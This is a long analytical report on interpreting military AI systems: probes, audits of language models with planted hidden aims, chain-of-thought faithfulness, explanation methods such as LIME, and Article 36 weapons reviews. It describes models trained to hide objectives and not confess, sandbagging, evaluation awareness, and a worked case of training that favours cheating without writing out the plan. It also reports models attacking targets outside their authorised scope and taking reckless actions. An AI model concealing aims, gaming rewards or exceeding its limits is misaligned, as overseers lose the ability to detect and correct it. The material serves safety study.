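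The toy network shows why this check is needed. When both hidden units are active, h₁ − 2h₂ equals 3 × length − heat − 1. A probe that computed this quantity would be a decent detector of vehicles that are long for their heat, such as buses. Suppose the researcher raises the quantity by adding 0.1 to h₁ and subtracting 0.2 from h₂. The score stays at 2 × 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.8, so this quantity makes no difference to the output. If she adds 0.1 to h₁ and leaves h₂ alone, the score rises to 1.0. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the network uses it.

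### Looking for a planted aim

To test whether such tools can uncover an aim, researchers need a system whose aim they already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know about the training then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. This suggests that access matters, but four teams are very few, and the experiment can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

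Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the exercise many times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. These ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which would matter to a defence ministry. Some copies learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method only showed the copy examples of not confessing, while the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining the behaviours with these training methods produced 56 models.

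The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each target model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools needed no access to the target's internals. They used another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. The most successful tool had the target continue raw text outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

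Five other tools did use internals: two forms of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens converts activations at a middle layer directly into predicted words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language. The table shows the tools' average effect compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate with internal tools |
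|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Some tools did better on particular behaviours than the averages suggest. In a version of one model that was trained on documents, the planted behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the activation oracle. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and none of the internal tools helped the agent find this. A tool that made the model write the *user's* next message did help, because the invented users repeatedly claimed to work at Anthropic.

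Extra information could make the agent a worse investigator because it often pursued false leads. Steering towards honesty cut its success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have. In other runs, the agent had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. For example, one model tended to write code that passed only the tests it was given. The SAE picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles.

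These results partly reflect the skill of one fairly small model, and a better investigator might do more with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves readable traces in the activations. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training could be more diffuse.

Some evidence suggests that chat falls short when a model acts on a bias without writing about it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) set an agent to find biases planted in a group of clinical models. Without internal tools, the agent's success correlated closely with how often a model mentioned the bias in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering (the rank correlation was 0.79). The hard cases were mostly models that rarely or never mentioned the bias they acted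 on. Chat can also fall short when models sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators could not reliably identify the sandbagging models from behaviour alone.

### Words a model is ready to use

A newer method looks for concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In the toy network, adding 0.1 to the first hidden unit raises the score by 0.2, so the slope is 2. For a language model, they calculate how a small change in each activation at a middle layer would alter the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average these slopes over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J for each layer. Apart from some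 rescaling, the lens then computes

word scores = W × J × h,

where h is the list of activations at the middle layer and W is the model's own table for turning final activations into words. The words with the highest scores are the ones those activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging matters because it picks out concepts the model could bring up in many contexts, not only the one at hand.

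When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the five numbers. Meanwhile, a lens for reading the model's internal representations picked up "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". When the researchers suppressed this set of representations, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, so the representations affect what the model can do.

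The method also found traces of planted aims. In a model trained to appease the biases of the programs that scored it, the lens produced the words "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick". These results are encouraging, but Gurnee and colleagues already knew what was wrong with both models. An auditor who didn't know would also find "trick" in many harmless places, such as a request for help with a card game.

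Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. In its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could easily miss a concept such as "collateral damage". Its output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, and most of a model's features lie outside the set of representations it finds. The lens could therefore miss an aim that worked through those other features.

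### Internal evidence in Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and several from 2026 use evidence from the model's internal workings. In February, Anthropic used activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's finding on evaluation awareness, which was that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when nothing in its output mentioned the difference.

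A tester who finds a model's internal representation of being tested can suppress it and run the test again, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. According to allthings.how, a technology site, fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned evaluation, but suppressing the representation increased deceptive behaviour by more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic had not fully resolved that finding before the release. Gurnee and colleagues similarly report that ablating representations such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before.

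This may be the most useful thing testers have gained from internal access so far, because it addresses a problem that more trials can't solve. But the result could also occur because removing any direction of that size disrupts the model and makes it behave worse. A tester can check this by removing random directions of the same size and comparing the results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, puts its analysis of internals in the part on how reliable the alignment assessment is. The finding that Opus 5 was Anthropic's most aligned model to date came from an automated audit of its behaviour. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk as very low. In September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised the rating to low, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its stated reason was therefore what models had done,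 not anything it had found inside them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, kept the rating at low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the broader argument that severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". According to the report, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment unlikely. Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the models' actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

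The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims, which is justified if the claims could fail only for different reasons. But evaluation awareness could undermine at least two of them at once, since Anthropic tested its earlier models too. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique by an outside reader, adds that many of the AI evaluators come from the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

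### From a deception feature to an intention to deceive

Suppose a model that plans convoy routes wrongly marks a road as clear while a feature that researchers have labelled "deception" is active. The feature could be active because the system meant to deceive its users, or only because deception is the topic, as it would be if the model were summarising a spy novel.

The *AgentDecept* experiment shows that a probe can find a strong signal of deception in a model that is only processing another model's deception. The researchers ran GLM-4.7-Flash on records from Gemini, a Google model, and applied the probe to GLM-4.7-Flash's activations. The probe detected falsification, although GLM-4.7-Flash had falsified nothing. This ability is still useful for monitoring.

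Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated it was "aware" that these actions were transgressive. The model's activations may well have distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones. That doesn't show that breaking the rule was part of the aim, since a driver on the way to a hospital can notice that she is speeding without speeding being her purpose.

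Intervening on the feature gives better evidence. If turning it down makes the convoy model report the road correctly and leaves its other reports unchanged, the feature probably helped to cause the false report. If nothing changes, the feature may still have contributed, because other directions in the model's activations could carry similar information and keep the behaviour intact. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe for deception, removed the direction it found from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no signal was left. They found about 20 directions in one model and nearly 100 in two others.

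Finding an internal feature that causes a system to make false reports is not enough to show that the system intends to deceive. In the ordinary sense, a system intends to deceive only if it represents the report as false and produces it because of what a reader would come to believe. Each condition needs its own evidence, and researchers disagree about what counts as representing something. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should work with philosophers to clarify such concepts. For many military purposes the causal finding would be enough, since a buyer can reject a system with an internal mechanism that produces false reports without settling whether the system intends to deceive.

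A system's values are harder to detect than its lies because researchers have no known answers to check their findings against. They can look up whether a building was a hospital or a road was clear, but they have no collection of ordinary AI systems whose values are already known. They can instead test systems in which they have deliberately planted aims, though those aims may be unusually easy to detect. Some legal categories also lack known answers. In disputed cases, a probe for "civilian taking a direct part in hostilities" would reflect the opinions of whoever labelled its examples.

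A search that finds no sign of deception is even harder to interpret. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but that proving a network contains no mechanism for deception seems extremely hard, because they might have missed it.

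The success rates in *AuditBench* can be used to estimate how much a clean result should reassure an auditor. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden aim, and she tests it with a method that finds such aims 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability drops to 0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. With the average success rate on the benchmark's hardest models, 22.2%, it drops only to 8%. She can't tell which rate to use, because nobody knows which of the test models a real system resembles.

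### How much to expect from interpretability

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The comparison is partly apt, since a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without understanding the whole brain. But doctors learned to read scans by comparing them with what surgeons and pathologists later found, and AI researchers can make that kind of comparison only for the planted aims.

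In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network from its component mechanisms upwards, has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort. They attribute this failure to a mistaken assumption. In their view, a large network is a complex system, like the weather, and may have no explanation in terms of small parts that is short enough for a person to grasp. They would start instead from patterns across many neurons. They also note that researchers at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority.

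The claim "failed to provide insight" now looks too strong. Gurnee and colleagues changed a model's reasoning by suppressing representations they had already identified, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model. But much of the recent success fits the critics' advice fairly well. Probes and steering work with patterns across many neurons and don't require reverse-engineering the network, while SAEs gave little benefit overall in *AuditBench*.

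Nanda has moved in a similar direction without giving up on the field. In a 2025 post, he expects no current method, including interpretability, to become highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, and he treats interpretability as one layer of defence among several. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he called himself a "big convert to probes". The interviewer, Wiblin, says in his introduction that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the programme is "probably dead". Wiblin gives the autonomous operation of military equipment as an example of what is at stake, and says that nobody can currently tell which models, if any, to trust with it.

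In December 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on practical tasks. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he used Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as an example, because simple steering had worked better there than more complex methods.

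*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to Nanda, objects that judging interpretability by its results on such tasks rewards whatever improves the score, even if nobody understands the network better. It also points out that a tool which translates activations into sentences can describe thoughts the network never had. That is a serious risk with activation oracles, whose fluent descriptions could easily persuade an official who can't check them. But an auditor can test a description by steering, and a defence ministry choosing a system this year can't wait until researchers fully understand how it works.

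The case for adding internal checks depends on whether they catch faults that behavioural tests miss. If each method misses 30% of dangerous faults and the misses are independent, the two together miss 9%, but if both miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing. Nanda hopes that interpretability will provide an independent check, and the evaluation-awareness experiments are a good reason to think that it sometimes does. Nobody has yet measured how often the two methods miss the same faults in a military system.

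## Can a system's own explanations be trusted?

An official who can't interpret activations can still ask a system why it recommended a strike, and many systems will produce an answer. "Explanation" can mean three things here. Some models are simple enough that the model itself is the explanation, such as an alarm that goes off whenever an object approaches at more than 300 metres a second. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the decision, such as a heat map meant to show which pixels most affected the output. A language model can also give reasons in words, in its answer or in its chain of thought. Heat maps and written reasons can be wrong about what caused a decision, but the alarm's rule can't be, because it is what sets off the alarm.

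### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She pointed out that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. In his Lieber Institute article, Sullivan suggests that this belief is one reason recent military AI policies have moved away from explainability.

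Rudin's advice is easiest to follow when the inputs already mean something to people, such as speed and altitude. For pixels or text, designers can use a concept bottleneck, a network that first estimates human concepts and then computes its output from them. Suppose a targeting model estimates "gun barrel" at 0.9 and "red cross" at 0.1, with weights of 2 and −5. The score is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, and a reader can see how much each concept contributed, but not how the network got 0.1 from the pixels. If the estimate was low only because mud covered the red cross on an ambulance, the score would be wrong and the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

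*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to a language model with 8 billion parameters and a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Part of each prediction still bypasses the named concepts, though the share that goes through them grew with scale. These are a company's results on its own fairly small model, but they are a good reason not to assume that readable models always perform much worse.

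### How a post-hoc explanation works

Many organisations already have an opaque model and want an explanation of it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that works with any classifier, because it needs only the inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of an input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. The fit minimises

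Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the classifier's output for an altered copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original. LIME also limits the number of terms in g so that a person can read it. For photographs, it alters the input by greying out patches, and for text by removing words.

For the toy vehicle classifier from the start of this report, slightly changing the two measurements is simpler. An object with heat 0.8 and length 0.1, perhaps a bonfire, scores 0.20, which the classifier counts as military.

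| Heat | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The linear model g = heat − length − 0.5 fits all five rows exactly. Its weights are 1 for heat and −1 for length, so near this object, the classifier scores hotter and shorter objects higher. An engineer who knows that tanks are not shorter than cars would have good reason to investigate.

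### Two methods, one decision

Another common approach compares the input with a reference. Suppose the reference is a typical vehicle, with heat 0.5 and length 0.6. Replacing the bonfire's length with 0.6 raises its score from 0.2 to 0.5, so by this method its short length counted against the military label, contrary to the impression LIME gave.

Both calculations are correct. At heat 0.8, the score falls as length rises from 0 to 0.2 and climbs after that, so a small change and a large one have opposite effects. LIME alone can also produce conflicting explanations. If the fit uses lengths from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1 and weights them equally, the weight on length becomes about +0.43. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that LIME's random sampling adds further uncertainty.

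Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this type depends on such choices, and that when methods disagree, their results may be answers to different questions. They want researchers to report the choices along with the result. This seems right, but an operator whose screen displays "main factor: length" would probably never see those choices.

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreement. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one with a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and the other with it counting against. The researchers also compared six methods on several models. For a network that classified criminal defendants by their risk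 of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Agreement was much better in some cases, such as between two methods that worked on patches of photographs, which had a rank correlation of 0.90. But when the researchers asked practitioners how they resolved disagreements, in 86% of responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

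Agreement between methods wouldn't prove that they were right. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and his colleagues published a simple check for heat maps. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and made the maps again. Some popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned.

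*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) finds that methods based on slopes are more stable under noise than SHAP, a popular alternative that averages each input's effect over many combinations of the others. Stability does not show that an explanation is correct either, since it can be stable and still wrong every time. Explanations can also be manipulated. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which attackers produced arbitrary heat maps while barely changing the predictions. A defence ministry should therefore be wary of heat maps that only the supplier can generate.

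### Faults that explanations have exposed

Despite these problems, post-hoc explanations have found faults that test scores missed. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on a new collection of websites.

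A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but reached 69.0% on the websites. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. People with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the better one after comparing explanations.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, 10 of whom trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor in its predictions rose from 12 to 25. The experiment didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would also have reduced trust in one.

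In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched an explainable AI programme. According to its stated aim, which Sullivan quotes, soldiers would need explainable AI to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners. To trust a system appropriately, soldiers should trust it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Explanations that made them trust every output more would fail to meet this standard, even if the soldiers liked them. The experiment with the two text classifiers is closer to what DARPA's aim requires, because people had to tell a better system from a worse one.

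### Testing a model's stated reasons

A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is easier to read than its weights, and researchers can test whether it reveals what influenced an answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as having influenced the answer and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

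*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young tested 12 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was not strongly related to model size.

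The 25% and 70% figures, a year apart, are not comparable enough to show an improvement. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate went from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even for the same 10,276 cases, classifying the responses differently gave 82.6%.

How often models acknowledged a hint also varied widely with the type of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and 35.5% of those that said the model had given the same answer before. So the models disclosed obvious rule-breaking more often than ordinary social pressure.

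The final answer a user sees may be less informative than the full record. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, influenced a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't. These figures come from keyword searches, and a model can mention a professor's opinion without admitting that it decided the answer. Still, an army that stored only final answers would lose much of the evidence about what influenced them.

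Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. If a false statement in the third step makes no difference, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

### How training can teach concealment

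A model's stated reasoning can help to catch misconduct even if it leaves out some causes of the model's behaviour. Researchers call a model *monitorable* to the extent that a person or another model can detect its misbehaviour from the available record. Using such a monitor in training to penalise a model whenever its reasoning contains a plan to cheat can backfire.

Suppose a coding model gets 1 point for passing a set of tests and loses 1 point if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. Honest work passes 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6 points on average. Cheating always passes, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0 if the model writes out the plan and 1 if it doesn't. Training therefore favours cheating without writing out the plan. This can happen even if the model has no wish to deceive, because the penalty applies only to the written plan.

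Rewarding a model only for its results doesn't guarantee candid reasoning either. According to Young, when Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. However, OpenAI says the findings are "largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which testers instruct the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also says Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

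The qualification is fair as far as deliberate evasion goes, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a decline in tests where nobody asked the model to hide anything. Most of it came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, and much of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. An empty record is at least easy to notice. A more troubling result came from health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning offered what looked like an independent rationale. (Astra's final answers did cite the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's.)

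OpenAI also measured how well Astra could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a prompt told Astra to think about anything except the question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, so the answer evidently didn't depend on the written reasoning.

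OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's chain of thought became harder to monitor, but it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. If that is right, developers can lose monitorability even when they avoid training against a monitor. The loss is limited so far, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text.

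Other records can make up for some of the decline. In a test that simulated sabotage of OpenAI's code, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that could see its actions as well as its reasoning. But actions are less useful for detecting deliberate underperformance, because a bad answer may be an honest mistake.

The chain of thought can still supply evidence that actions alone don't. The system card describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Astra often attacked simulated targets outside its authorised scope. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to produce such behaviour, its reasoning always considered the scope, so simple ignorance of the limits is an unlikely explanation. The reasoning also often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear whether Astra would attack real targets outside its scope.

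### What a commander or a court could infer

Suppose an intelligence officer includes a note in a decision-support system's prompt that a building is probably a command post, and the system then recommends striking it as a command post. The commander needs to know whether the system found independent evidence or just repeated the officer's hunch. The system's chain of thought cites radio traffic but doesn't mention the note.

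The omission is only weak evidence that the note didn't determine the recommendation. If there was a 50% chance that it did, and the system discloses such influence 53.9% of the time (the rate for the professor hints), the omission lowers that chance only to about 32%. This assumes that the system never reports an influence that didn't exist, and the rate for multiple-choice questions may not carry over to targeting. She would learn more by having someone run the system again without the note. If the recommendation disappears, it depended on the note, and she shouldn't count it as a second source.

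The cited radio traffic is useful in a different way, because her staff can check it. If the intercepts exist and point to a headquarters, they support the strike whether or not they caused the recommendation. If they don't exist, she has a strong reason to hold fire. An explanation can direct her to evidence, but a plausible one shouldn't by itself make her much more confident in the target. An implausible one, such as a heat map centred on a shadow, is a good reason to examine the target again.

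A court may receive the system's explanation as evidence after a strike, whether or not the law requires one. If the military preserved the text shown on the commander's screen, that text helps establish what information she had when she decided, which is central to the reasonable-commander test. It doesn't establish what caused the system's output. For that, the court would need an expert to change one factor at a time and record the effect, using the same model version and settings and the original inputs.

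The court should be more suspicious of a heat map that one of the parties produced for the trial. It should ask which method and reference the party chose, whether other reasonable choices give the same result, and whether the map changes when someone randomises the model's weights. If the military has since retrained the model and kept no copy of the earlier version, nobody can run these checks, and the map is weak evidence of why the system selected that building.

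## Does the law of war permit weapons whose decisions cannot be explained?

A court can examine a weapon only after someone has used it, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires an earlier check, known as a weapons review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The Protocol does not mention explainability, so lawyers disagree about whether a state can comply with the Protocol while using a weapon whose decisions nobody can explain.

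### What a weapons review covers

Some weapons are unlawful wherever they are used. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, give the example of a machine that fires poison darts, which no targeting software could make lawful. The rule that matters for opaque software is the ban on indiscriminate weapons, which are those that users can't direct at a specific military target or whose effects they can't control.

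Whether a weapon is indiscriminate can depend on where its users intend to fire it. Kwik and Van Engers cite the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system that the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal considered indiscriminate because its users could not aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006) says that a reviewer can't assess a weapon in isolation from its expected method of use. A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon with conditions, such as use only on the open sea. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services for the Royal Air Force, adds in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that the reviewer need not consider uses that nobody intends, but that a change in the intended use requires further legal advice.

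Article 36 binds the parties to the Protocol, which the ICRC describes as the vast majority of states. The United States is not a party, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Lawand writes that the duty arguably extends to every state, because every state is forbidden to use illegal weapons and so must identify them. In *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), Assaad and Dorsey also write that the duty arguably reflects customary law. State practice gives this view limited support, since The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews. But a state gains little by skipping a review because, as Kwik and Van Engers point out, an indiscriminate weapon is illegal whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

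### Reviewing a trained model

The intended circumstances of use for an artillery shell are things like range and wind, but for a trained model they also include the data it will receive. Boothby wants testers to reproduce the type, sources and quantity of that data, as well as the tasks the system will perform.

He also says testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make a system malfunction, including bias, hacking and deception by the AI. Nobody can complete that list for an opaque model doing a complex task. IHL does not demand perfection, and Kwik and Van Engers note that no weapon has ever been 100% accurate. They urge states to consider what numerical standard of reliability would be acceptable for opaque AI, since an unforeseen situation could always cause a bad output.

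Updates create a different problem. According to The Strategist, the ICRC holds that a modification triggers a new review if it affects how the weapon is used. Retraining can easily have that effect. Wood and Hamilton (2026) observe in *Winning by the Rules* that even small changes to the training data can significantly change a model's behaviour, and that testing a version can take longer than developing the next one.

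Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens during development. This would probably catch many problems sooner. But the companies would decide when to consult the advisers, and somebody would still have to test the version that goes into the weapon.

A military can also start using a system in ways its review did not cover, without any change to the software. Assaad and Dorsey describe how Project Maven, a US system for analysing video, acquired targeting functions after its operators experimented with it. A review of its use for video analysis would not cover targeting. They also think that Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle pass a formal review, because the main problem is how the military used them.

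Combining models makes the reviewer's job harder still. Kwik and Van Engers point out that a system can be opaque as a whole even if people can interpret each model in it, and that functions such as navigation can affect whom the weapon attacks. For example, a missile's navigation model might have learned to approach ships from behind, where their radar is weaker, while its recognition model was tested mostly on side views. Each model could work as its own tests predicted, but the missile would have to recognize ships from an angle that those tests rarely covered. A reviewer therefore has to test the complete system, and reconsider it when the developer replaces any of the models.

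### The case for requiring explanations

Sullivan argues that IHL depends on explanations even where its rules don't mention them. He accepts that AI may identify ordinary military targets more accurately than people do, but he worries about distinction when civilians may be taking part in the fighting. A commander has to judge honestly from the available facts, which is difficult if she doesn't know which facts led the system to label someone a fighter.

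He argues similarly that, when taking precautions, a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information made it a target and how the system weighed that information. She must also take constant care to spare civilians, which requires her to notice when the situation has changed. She could lose control of the proportionality assessment altogether, because she would not know how the system had balanced civilian harm against military advantage.

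The argument about verification is too hasty, because a commander can check a target with a second sensor or a scout without learning how the recognition system produced its label. She can also have her own reasons for the attack, different from the system's. For instance, she might know that the area is closed to merchant ships, that the system has a good record in similar waters, and that the vessel's radio emissions match those of a warship.

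Sullivan's argument is more convincing when the label is the only evidence, and most convincing for proportionality. A good test record can substitute for reasons only if testers know the right answers. They can know whether a ship is a warship, but except in extreme cases they can't know whether civilian harm is "excessive". A commander who let a system make that judgment would therefore have neither a record to rely on nor reasons to examine.

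Kwik and Van Engers start instead from the fact that the law's rules refer to what an attacker expects or anticipates, so she has to be able to foresee roughly what her weapon will do. They find no explicit ban on opaque AI in IHL, but conclude that *fully* opaque AI makes many of the obligations difficult or impossible to fulfil, so one could argue that states can't use it lawfully.

Yet they don't ask for explanations during an attack, because a commander can't audit an algorithm when lives are at stake. They think she needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation in front of her. Knowing how its inputs affect its outputs would probably be enough. They want engineers to build interpretability into the system from the start, use it to find weaknesses, and give commanders simple restrictions based on what they find.

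Kwik and Van Engers give the example of a Patriot air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One main cause was a failure to look properly for weaknesses during design, so the operators didn't know about them. But the operators mainly needed to know *when* the system would fail, and engineers can sometimes find that out by testing, without knowing why it fails. This puts Kwik and Van Engers closer to their opponents than their conclusion suggests.

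### The case for relying on predictability

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that people overrate explanations on the battlefield. In his view, it matters more that the people who deploy a weapon can predict when it will work and when it won't. He thinks explanations are mainly valuable to the engineers who design a system or investigate its mistakes.

His argument depends on how much supervision a weapon has. If no human is watching, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. An explanation given in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and type of lighting that might affect a decision, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

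Explanations could help a human supervisor, but they could also mislead. Wood borrows an example from Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier produced two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. One map showed the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", but they looked almost the same. An operator with seconds to decide might take such a map as a justification. Wood also worries that explainability will become a "check box", so that an army decides a system's explanations seem clear and assigns it to people who have barely used it.

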